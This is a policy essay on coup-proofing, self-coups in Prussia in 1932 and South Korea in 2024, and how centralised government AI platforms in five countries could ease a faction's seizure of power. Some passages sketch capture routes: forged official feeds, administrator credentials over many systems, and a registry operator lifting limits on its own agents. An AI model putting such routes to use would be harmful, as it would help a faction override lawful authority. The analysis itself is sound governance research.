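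Counterbalancing also has a serious drawback. Few coup attempts lead to civil war, but the risk is higher when an armed counterweight exists. De Bruin contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup attempt of 1963 with the one in 1965, which escalated into a civil war.

*Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) summarises other studies that reached different results. One found that the number of ground combat organisations had no significant effect on coups, but that paramilitary forces made coups rarer and less likely to succeed. Another found a turning point at two equally strong military organisations, after which adding more increased the risk of a coup. If that finding carried over to AI, a few strong, separate owners would be safer than dozens of weak ones, but nobody has tested whether it does.

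All this research is about protecting rulers from their soldiers. The standard list of coups, by Powell and Thyne (2011), leaves out cases in which the chief executive stays in office, and De Bruin says her book doesn't cover self-coups, in which leaders illegally seize more power than their office gives them. Her results therefore apply to a general plotting against a president, but provide little evidence about a president who plots to stay in office. A counterweight that answers to the president might even help the president carry out a self-coup. Her book also focuses on countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has.

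### Soldiers who join the side they expect to win

Davidson's claim that a tenth of an army can be enough rests on the work of Naunihal Singh. According to a library summary of his book *Seizing power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", in the words quoted by Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Officers in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers alive.

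Suppose an army has ten brigades and a plotter commands one of them. Each of the other nine commanders will join the coup once enough brigades seem to have joined. For one commander, one brigade is enough. Another needs two, three commanders need five each, and the remaining four need six, seven, eight and nine. If everyone knows the truth, two commanders join the plotter and the coup stalls at three brigades. But if the plotter announces on the radio that five brigades have joined, and the others believe it, five commanders join at once. With the plotter's own brigade that makes six, which is enough to bring in the next commander, and so on until all ten brigades have joined.

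Plotters can do the same thing in a meeting. Davidson told AXRP that a common tactic is to gather the top commanders, announce that all of them have already agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

The same bluff can also defeat a coup. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, they had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers, and the plotters called off their attack on the parliament.

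Singh's and De Bruin's accounts are more compatible than they seem. In Singh's account, a plotter needs to make it look as if nobody is resisting, and a presidential guard whose members expect to lose their jobs is likely to resist visibly. One unit firing back in public may do more damage to a coup than several units that quietly disapprove.

The theory has weaknesses. Orbach points to Tokyo in February 1936, where rebel officers had sympathisers among the generals until the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. His authority, which the rebels accepted as divine, mattered more than anyone's expectations about who would win. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station and declared victory on air, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, adds that Singh's statistics rest on only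 two factors, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups. Generals may succeed more often than captains simply because they command more troops.

### Systems that follow instructions

Neither account fits an AI system that obeys whoever has the right credentials. If such systems replaced the ten commanders, a radio announcement would change nothing, because control would depend on who could log in. Credentials for one system would give a plotter only that system, but an administrator's account covering eight would give control of all eight before anyone heard the news.

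Expectations would matter again if developers told the systems to obey only the lawful president. Each system would then need a way to determine who that was. If all ten relied on the same official feed, one forged message could get them all to obey the wrong person, whereas human commanders can check such a message by telephoning people they trust.

De Bruin's explanation doesn't apply directly to software either, because software has no job to lose. But its owners do, and they could order it to resist or instruct it in advance to defend the parliament against any armed force that arrives without authorisation. A false claim of victory would not discourage such a system, so it might be a more dependable counterweight than a frightened guard.

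Dividing automated forces might also be more dangerous. Soldiers who think they are losing usually surrender or run away, but automated forces might keep fighting until somebody with authority stopped them, which could increase the risk of civil war that De Bruin found. Singh rejected an older view that coups are battles won by the stronger and more skilful side, but that view could fit automated armies rather well. If it did, a plotter with a tenth of the force would usually lose unless, as in Davidson's example, the other nine-tenths did nothing.

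For now, people command nearly all armed force, and AI mostly advises them. Singh's account fits this arrangement best because plotters can still bluff a commander, including through a shared map like Maven's.

### Prussia, July 1932

Prussia held about three-fifths of Germany's population and had its own elected parliament, ministers and budget. It had tens of thousands of police, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the national army to 100,000 men. Its government, led by the Social Democrat Otto Braun, lost its majority in April 1932 but stayed on as a caretaker because the new parliament could not agree on a replacement.

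On 20 July the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed Prussia's government. He used a decree that President Paul von Hindenburg had signed under Article 48 of the constitution, which allowed emergency measures to restore public order. The decree made Papen commissioner for Prussia, with power to dismiss its ministers. Papen justified it by citing street fighting in Altona three days earlier, in which 18 people died. A second decree put Berlin and the surrounding province under army control.

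Soldiers arrested Berlin's police chief, his deputy and the commander of the uniformed police, and released them once they agreed to give up their duties. Prussia's interior minister, Carl Severing, had said he would yield only to force. He left his office that evening when a small group came with police officers to remove him. The rest of the police kept working under new superiors.

The Prussian ministers did not think they could win. The army backed the decree, nobody knew how many policemen would fight, and with more than five million Germans out of work a general strike looked hopeless. The ministers reasoned much as Singh's officers did, except that Papen hardly had to bluff. Historians still argue about whether resistance would have succeeded.

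Prussia went to court instead. In October, the constitutional court ruled that the decree could temporarily transfer the ministers' powers but could not remove them from office or take away their right to represent Prussia in the upper house. The ruling left Papen's commissioners in control of the police. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry and, with it, the police. Within weeks he had enrolled about 50,000 auxiliary police, mostly from the Nazi paramilitaries.

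Papen could take control of Prussia's police by replacing a few people at the top, without winning over each station. AI would make this even easier, since the new officials could also take over the administrators' accounts. American states have better legal protection, because no clause of the US Constitution lets a president dismiss a governor. Federal agencies are more like Prussia, because they have their own staff and systems but the president can lawfully replace the people who run them.

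### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea was much less formally divided than Germany. It has no state governments with their own forces, and the whole military answered to President Yoon Suk Yeol when he declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members demands it.

Yoon personally told special forces to block that vote, and the plan included arresting the leaders of both main parties, according to *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. The Assembly's speaker had to climb a wall to get into the building.

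Soldiers and officials obstructed the plan at several points. An officer in the command that defends the capital delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because the request to enter Seoul's airspace did not include a purpose. A colonel in the same command told his reinforcements to wait on the other side of a bridge. The special forces' commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, but said he had not obeyed. The deputy head of the intelligence service said he had refused to help with the arrests.

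The delays gave the 190 lawmakers who had got inside time to vote, and at about 1 a.m. they unanimously chose to end martial law. Yoon announced at about 4:30 that he would lift it. The vote was on live television, so soldiers could see that the order had lost its legal basis, which made it safer for them to stop obeying. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

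The two cases differ on all three barriers:

| Barrier | Prussia, 1932 | South Korea, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ownership | Existed but failed, because the state's police came with its ministries | Hardly existed, since the president commanded all the forces involved |
| Separate legal authority | Failed, because the emergency decree overrode it and the court ruled too late | Held, because parliament could end martial law itself that night |
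| Human refusal | Barely tried | Held in part, through delay more than open defiance |

South Korean officers had a strong reason to hesitate. Courts convicted two former presidents in the 1990s over an earlier coup, and later governments broke up the secret societies officers had used to plot, as The Politic's *A Six-Hour Coup* recounts. A scholar quoted there thinks this history and the country's standing as a democracy made a successful self-coup effectively impossible. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* concludes that democracy barely survived. That seems closer to the truth, because much depended on a few officers and on lawmakers being able to climb walls. Elite units did deploy, which GIGA (2025), a German research institute, connects to Yoon's politicisation of the security services.

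Later trials have revealed that military personnel did carry out an earlier part of Yoon's plan. Two months before the declaration, he ordered drones into North Korea to provoke a response that would justify martial law, and they carried out the operation. Yoon also received a prison sentence for this order. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that an appeals court reduced it from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. Anyone who knew only about the flights could have taken them for an ordinary secret mission. People cannot refuse to join a plot if their orders show them only a small part of it, and neither can an AI model that receives one narrow task at a time.

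Yoon also used the presidential security force against the police who came to arrest him. The force blocked the first attempt on 3 January 2025, and investigators did not detain him until 15 January. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that the court upheld his conviction for using the force this way and for other offenses in July 2026. Counterbalancing creates separate armed bodies like this force, which protected the leader who had attempted the self-coup.

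### If AI had done the soldiers' work

No past takeover involved AI doing the work of soldiers or officials, but the night in Seoul offers some clues about what would change. The airspace officer was applying a rule that software could have applied just as well, without the pressure of a career at risk. But a superior with the power to override the software might have done so in seconds rather than 40 minutes. Refusing to drag out lawmakers required judgment about an order from the president himself. A model would have refused only if its developers had prepared it for such an order and nobody had changed its instructions since.

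An automated force's speed could matter as much as its obedience. Lawmakers needed about two and a half hours from the declaration to gather and vote. An automated force already stationed in the capital could have closed the parliament building in minutes, so lawmakers would have had the legal power to end martial law but no place to meet and vote. A rule that let them vote remotely in an emergency would help, as long as the president's side did not control the network.

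Two cases chosen for their contrast cannot show how often each barrier works. According to Asia Times, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, more than half of them aimed at courts or legislatures. A much better estimate would come from recording, for each self-coup, who owned the forces, who could lawfully countermand the leader, and who refused to obey. That estimate would still be based on human soldiers.

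Takeovers can also fail after a successful coup. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it ruled. The soldiers still needed other people's cooperation to run the country. A regime with AI that could do those people's work might not need their cooperation.

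## Central AI units in the United Kingdom and Singapore compared with federal systems

The United Kingdom and Singapore, like South Korea, are unitary states, in which the national government has final legal authority. Each has a small central team that builds AI tools for civil servants. Germany, Canada and Australia are federations, like the United States. If dividing power by territory were the main protection against capture, the United Kingdom and Singapore should be much easier to capture than Germany, Canada and Australia.

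Building AI tools for the whole government and requiring departments to use them are separate roles, and a faction would gain most if the same people did both. A team that only builds the tools controls a platform but has to persuade departments to adopt it. The office that can require adoption may never write any software.

### What Britain's central units can order

Britain's Incubator for AI (i.AI) began in November 2023 with 30 staff (Trendall 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). By 2026 it had about 60, most of them from outside the civil service, according to its *About us* page. It named its main package of tools Humphrey, after the senior official in the sitcom *Yes Minister*. The package included Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations; Parlex, which analyses parliamentary debates; and tools for legal research and drafting briefings (London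 Daily, *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency*).

These tools do office work on a modest scale. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* page, Consult has handled 38 consultations in ten departments, and i.AI plans to offer it to every central department from 2027. Minute, which transcribes meetings, had 400 users in a trial with 22 local authorities. Extract, which digitises planning documents, became available to all English local authorities in May 2026. Someone who captured all three could distort what ministers hear from the public but couldn't use them to direct a police force.

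i.AI belongs to the Government Digital Service (GDS), which supports digital work across departments. GDS mostly persuades. In early 2026 it offered public bodies licences for Claude, Gemini and other coding tools, but only for up to six months, as the Central Digital and Data Office's *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government* (2026) explains. It also checked departments' digital spending plans for 2025 to 2028, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025).

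The UK central unit's strongest power was its control over departments' technology spending, and it has given up most of that control. Until 31 March 2026, departments needed central approval for spending above set thresholds. They now make most of these decisions themselves, according to the UK government's *Getting approval to spend money on a service*. The government's *Digital Assurance Playbook* makes an exception for spending that is novel, contentious or likely to set a costly precedent.

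Less than four months later, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved responsibility for AI closer to his office. He broke up the science and technology department, sent GDS to the culture department, and put the Cabinet Office in charge of AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A new AI Taskforce is meant to drive that adoption. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

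The people who build the government's AI tools and the people who set its AI strategy work in different departments. Dunlop calls this split a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government. The AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service (GDS). Dunlop notes that GDS struggled to change other departments even when it was in the Cabinet Office.

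The same split makes capture slightly harder for anyone except a prime minister, who can reverse it. i.AI and GDS had moved into the science department only in July 2024 (National Audit Office, *DSIT overview 2024-25*, 2025). In October 2025 Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, gave the Cabinet Office overall responsibility for digital identity through a written statement that took effect immediately (UK Parliament, *Machinery of Government*, 2025). Nine months later Burnham moved digital identity policy to the culture department.

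### Departments, hospitals, police and devolved governments

British law gives most powers to the minister in charge of a department, not to the prime minister or the Cabinet Office. A prime minister who wants a department to use AI in a particular way has to persuade its minister or appoint another. Departments also run their own tools. According to the Government Digital Service's *The Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2025), the education department was building a store of teaching content for AI tools under a program in which the department responsible for a project owns the result.

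Central government influences AI use in the health service largely through funding. The NHS AI Diagnostic Fund has supported millions of scans, but hospital trusts are separate legal bodies with their own contracts. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services.

Police are further from central control, because England and Wales have 43 territorial forces and ministers cannot direct a chief constable's operations. That independence protects against a minister who wants opponents arrested, but it doesn't ensure that each force uses AI carefully. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

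The devolved governments decide how i.AI's work applies in their areas. They sometimes choose to take part. For example, the first live test of Consult was on a Scottish Government consultation. However, they have less legal protection than American states, because the UK Parliament could take back their powers with an ordinary act.

### Whether the British centre has cut duplication

The evidence so far is mostly negative. In June 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS) reviewed its prominent AI projects and found that departments had repeatedly done similar work in parallel (*What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme*, 2026). It plans to support fewer, larger projects. A report by MPs had already warned that none of the government's initiatives stopped departments from building duplicate tools (Global Government Forum, *Skills gaps harming public sector AI adoption,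 warns UK spending watchdog*).

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also feared that the digital centre would lack the authority to change how other departments buy technology, Computer Weekly reports. The centre's new team of buying experts was to have 24 people. Government technology costs £26 billion a year, according to *Rewiring the state* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of a House of Commons science committee report.

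The most thorough audit concerns payroll, finance and personnel software, not AI. Since 2004, British governments have tried to make departments share these systems. The current plan would group departments into five clusters, each with one system, and the Treasury has committed £1.15 billion to the work since 2021. The National Audit Office's *Update on government shared services* (2026) found some progress but no single owner at the centre with a clear mandate to bring departments in. The clusters had also set up their software so differently that combining their data would take further work.

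The auditors treat the incompatible systems as a failure, and for taxpayers they are. But a faction that wanted a single personnel file on all of the about 470,000 civil servants the clusters are meant to cover would face the same incompatibility.

### Singapore's single hierarchy

Singapore has a much shorter reporting chain. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) answers to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Open Government Products, an independent division of GovTech, launched the chatbot Pair in 2023.

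GovInsider's *Government's role important to ensure use of AI for public good* reports that 148 agencies had adopted Pair by October 2024 and that about half of its 55,000 users were active. A Straits Times story carried by Magzter reported about 50,000 regular users in May 2025. BritCham Singapore's *S'pore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* reports that more than half of the 150,000 public officers used Pair regularly by June 2026. No tool in Britain's Humphrey package is used by anywhere near that share of the workforce.

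Pair cost S$13.19 per user in late 2024, according to Open Government Products, and officers use it for free. It has more than 75,000 regular users, but Open Government Products listed only eight people working on it in one recent quarter, five of them engineers. Someone who wanted to slant Pair's answers would therefore have few people to recruit or deceive, although GovTech's wider security staff might notice.

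GovTech is now adding AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. It is testing a suite called AI Assistant Desk and expects to release it more widely later in 2026. The suite will include a registry that records who owns each agent and what it does (The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*, 2026). Central controls can stop agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government (HRD's *New AI tool suite for Singapore's public officers underway*). GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, said these controls would stay in place when agencies added or replaced vendors' tools.

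This is good security design, but it also gives power to whoever runs the platform. An investigator could use the registry to trace a harmful action to the agent's owner, but a faction that ran the registry could see which agencies relied on which agents and lift the restrictions on its own agents. This power will matter more if agents start to handle decisions about the public. Singapore's government has already experimented with them for licence applications and social assistance, according to the digital minister, Josephine Teo (cited in Malay Mail, 2026).

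Singapore's agencies keep some independence, since GovTech's AIBots service lets officers build tools for their own work. But the people who build the tools, the people who set the security rules and the ministers who could order everyone to comply all belong to one hierarchy under one cabinet, and Singapore has no state governments outside it.

### Germany, Canada and Australia

Germany created a federal digital ministry in May 2025, and most federal ministries need its consent for major technology spending. GDS was then about to lose a similar power. The federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof (2026), discusses the German ministry's power in a chapter on securing efficiency. That power doesn't extend to the 16 states, which run most police forces and much of the administration that citizens deal with.

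German officials are nevertheless building shared platforms. KIPITZ serves the federal administration and is managed jointly by three federal bodies, according to the OECD's entry on *AI Plattform "KIPITZ"* (2025). According to T-Systems' *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026), Deutsche Telekom and SAP won a contract in May 2026 for another platform, intended for federal, state and municipal governments. Earlier that month, Baden-Württemberg, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia had agreed in *Ein Zukunftsbund für Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2026) to develop a joint platform of their own.

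If all 16 states joined the Telekom platform, they would stay legally independent but share one host. The states have a say in such choices through the IT Planning Council, where they sit with the federal government. The council agreed to offer states a trial of a federal catalogue of AI tools, with the federal government paying for the pilot (IT-Planungsrat, 2025).

Shared Services Canada, which runs the federal government's core technology, is Canada's central builder of government AI tools. Its chatbot, CANChat, had about 5,300 pilot users in June 2025 (iPhone in Canada's *Ottawa Tells Federal Workers* (2025)) and later spread to more than 20 departments (Shared Services Canada's *CANChat*). Users can choose among models from Cohere, a Canadian developer, and from Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to The Logic. Users may not use CANChat for sensitive or classified work, and the agency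 can shut it down without notice.

The contract for Cohere's models in CANChat was worth C$339,000 (The Logic), a small fraction of the roughly C$831 million in AI spending that Canadian departments and agencies reported between January 2023 and March 2026, as calculated by The Canadian Press. The industry department has a separate Cohere deployment. Another central unit has only an advisory role, telling officials about the rules and about similar projects elsewhere in government.

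The central translation tool has spread further, expanding from a pilot in seven departments to the whole federal government in June 2026 (Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026)). Departments may accept a shared tool more readily when it does a single routine job well.

Australia has made the largest central investment of the three. The government allotted A$166.4 million over three years from 2025–26 to expand its GovAI platform and build a chatbot for all federal staff, according to the Department of Finance (2026), which runs GovAI. Trials of the chatbot were due to start in April 2026, with a wider test in July (Australian Government's *GovAI Chat*). But agencies can also buy commercial services or commission their own, under the three-tier approach in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Tools*.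 *Dept of Finance sounds out market for future expansion* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Department of Finance was already asking companies about expanding GovAI and about possible alternatives to it.

| Layer of control | United Kingdom | Singapore | Germany | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Ministers run departments; the prime minister appoints them | One cabinet over all ministries | Federal ministers, with states outside their command | Federal cabinet, with provinces outside its command | Federal cabinet, with states outside its command |
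| Contracts and money | Departments make most decisions | GovTech provides Pair free | Digital ministry must consent to major federal spending | Departments buy much of their own AI | Central funding for GovAI; agencies may buy other tools |
| Platform | i.AI's tools beside departments' own | GovTech runs Pair and the controls on agents | A federal platform, a planned national one and a planned joint one by three states | Shared Services Canada runs CANChat | Department of Finance runs GovAI |
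| Model | Several vendors | Outside vendors, which GovTech can replace | Models on federal or contracted platforms | Four developers in CANChat | Several models in GovAI Chat |
| Data | Departments, health bodies and police hold their own | Pair can search officers' shared files | States hold their own records | No sensitive or classified data in CANChat | GovAI Chat designed to handle sensitive government data |

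Within the national government, control of AI doesn't look much more dispersed in the three federations than in Britain. Germany's digital ministry has more control over other ministries' spending than GDS does, and Australia plans a single chatbot for all federal employees. Federalism matters outside the national government, where states and provinces control their own police and records. Singapore is the outlier because hardly any layer there has an owner outside the national executive.

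### What restrains a central system without states

Parliament can remove a prime minister by a simple majority, whereas removing a US president by impeachment takes two-thirds of the Senate. AI that ran every department would not change how MPs vote. Parliament's power to remove a prime minister is a weaker protection when one party dominates. Singapore's People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and won 87 of the 97 elected seats in 2025, so some of its own MPs would have to revolt to remove a prime minister.

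MPs also need to know which AI systems the government uses. heise online's *Invisible Revolution* reports that when Germany's Left Party asked where federal bodies used AI, the government supplied tables and references to databases but refused to give a total. British departments must publish records of the algorithms they use in making decisions, with exemptions for matters such as national security (PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025)), and these exemptions cover much of the AI a faction would want to control.

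British courts can act quickly against a prime minister. In September 2019 the Supreme Court annulled Boris Johnson's suspension of Parliament two weeks after it began. But British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so a government with a loyal majority could legalise an AI system that a court had stopped. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can strike down legislation, and in 2023 it rejected laws that the states of Hesse and Hamburg had passed to let police run automated analysis across their databases. In that case a national court corrected a problem that federalism had created.

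Britain's civil servants stay when governments change and are supposed to be politically impartial, which gives them some reason to resist a partisan order. But their leaders are not secure. Starmer dismissed the head of the civil service, Chris Wormald, in February 2026, and according to *Civil Service Reform 28*, a history of changes to Whitehall, the reasons were never entirely clear.

Independent auditors can expose a badly run central system but cannot switch it off. The National Audit Office reports to Parliament, not to ministers, so a prime minister can't suppress its findings. But its audits depend on what departments record. The Cabinet Office couldn't make its own clusters send accurate monthly figures, and an auditor would need far better records to find out which agents had searched for a minister's critics.

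### Why years without a coup are weak evidence

No faction has used these central systems to seize power, but that is weak evidence that they are safe, because coups are very rare in rich democracies and the oldest of these tools dates from 2023.

If each of the five countries had a one in 1,000 chance of a coup each year, the chance of no coup in any of them over three years would be 98.5 percent. If central AI tripled the annual risk, that chance would be 95.6 percent. Three years without a coup would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether central AI raises the risk. The tools mostly summarise documents, so even a long record would reveal little about systems that decide claims or command drones.

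### How governments handled contested orders

Orders that departments resisted are more informative. Britain's Cabinet Office says departments must join the shared back-office systems. But by early 2026 the Treasury and the education department, which already have modern software, hadn't committed to joining and wanted to see the likely costs first. Several clusters also preferred the recruitment tools in their own software to a planned central platform, and raised concerns at various points from 2023. In October 2025 the Cabinet Office agreed to cut the platform back, at an estimated cost of £26 million to £38 million.

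Officials did not need courage, because they had working alternatives and an ordinary argument about value for money, and the Treasury is hard for any department to pressure. The American agencies that dropped Claude within days had a much easier order to carry out. Delay seems to be common even without a dispute. In Australia, only 37 of 104 federal bodies had reported appointing a chief AI officer by 22 May 2026, less than six weeks before the deadline.

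These orders were lawful, or at least nobody claimed otherwise. Cases in which a government used records for a purpose that people had not expected are closer to what a faction would do. Four such cases ended or narrowed in different ways:

| Country | Use of records | What limited it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The IRS gave immigration officers taxpayers' addresses | A court ruling | About 4 months |
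| Singapore | Police could obtain data from a Covid contact-tracing app | A new law after a public outcry | 11 months from the app's launch |
| United Kingdom | The NHS gave immigration officers patients' addresses under a 2017 agreement | Pressure from MPs and doctors | 16 months |
| Australia | Robodebt matched tax and welfare records to demand repayments | A legal challenge | More than 4 years |

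GovTech built Singapore's contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, and ministers said the government would use its data only to trace infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could obtain the data too. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law the next month that still let police use the data, but only for seven kinds of serious crime.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the more worrying case because the usual restraints were all in place. It estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded money back. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that this had no legal basis, but the scheme still ran from 2015 until late 2019. A royal commission later criticised senior officials for failing to act on the problem. The states couldn't stop the scheme because the federal government pays welfare benefits using its own records.

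Among these four cases, the fastest and the slowest corrections both happened in federations. The speed of correction seems to have depended more on how soon outsiders learned of the practice and whether someone with standing went to court than on whether the country was a federation. Four well-known cases can't establish this, because they exclude every misuse that stayed secret. Researchers could build a better comparison from audit reports and court files by recording when each order took effect, which officials objected, what happened to those officials, and how many records had moved before anyone intervened.
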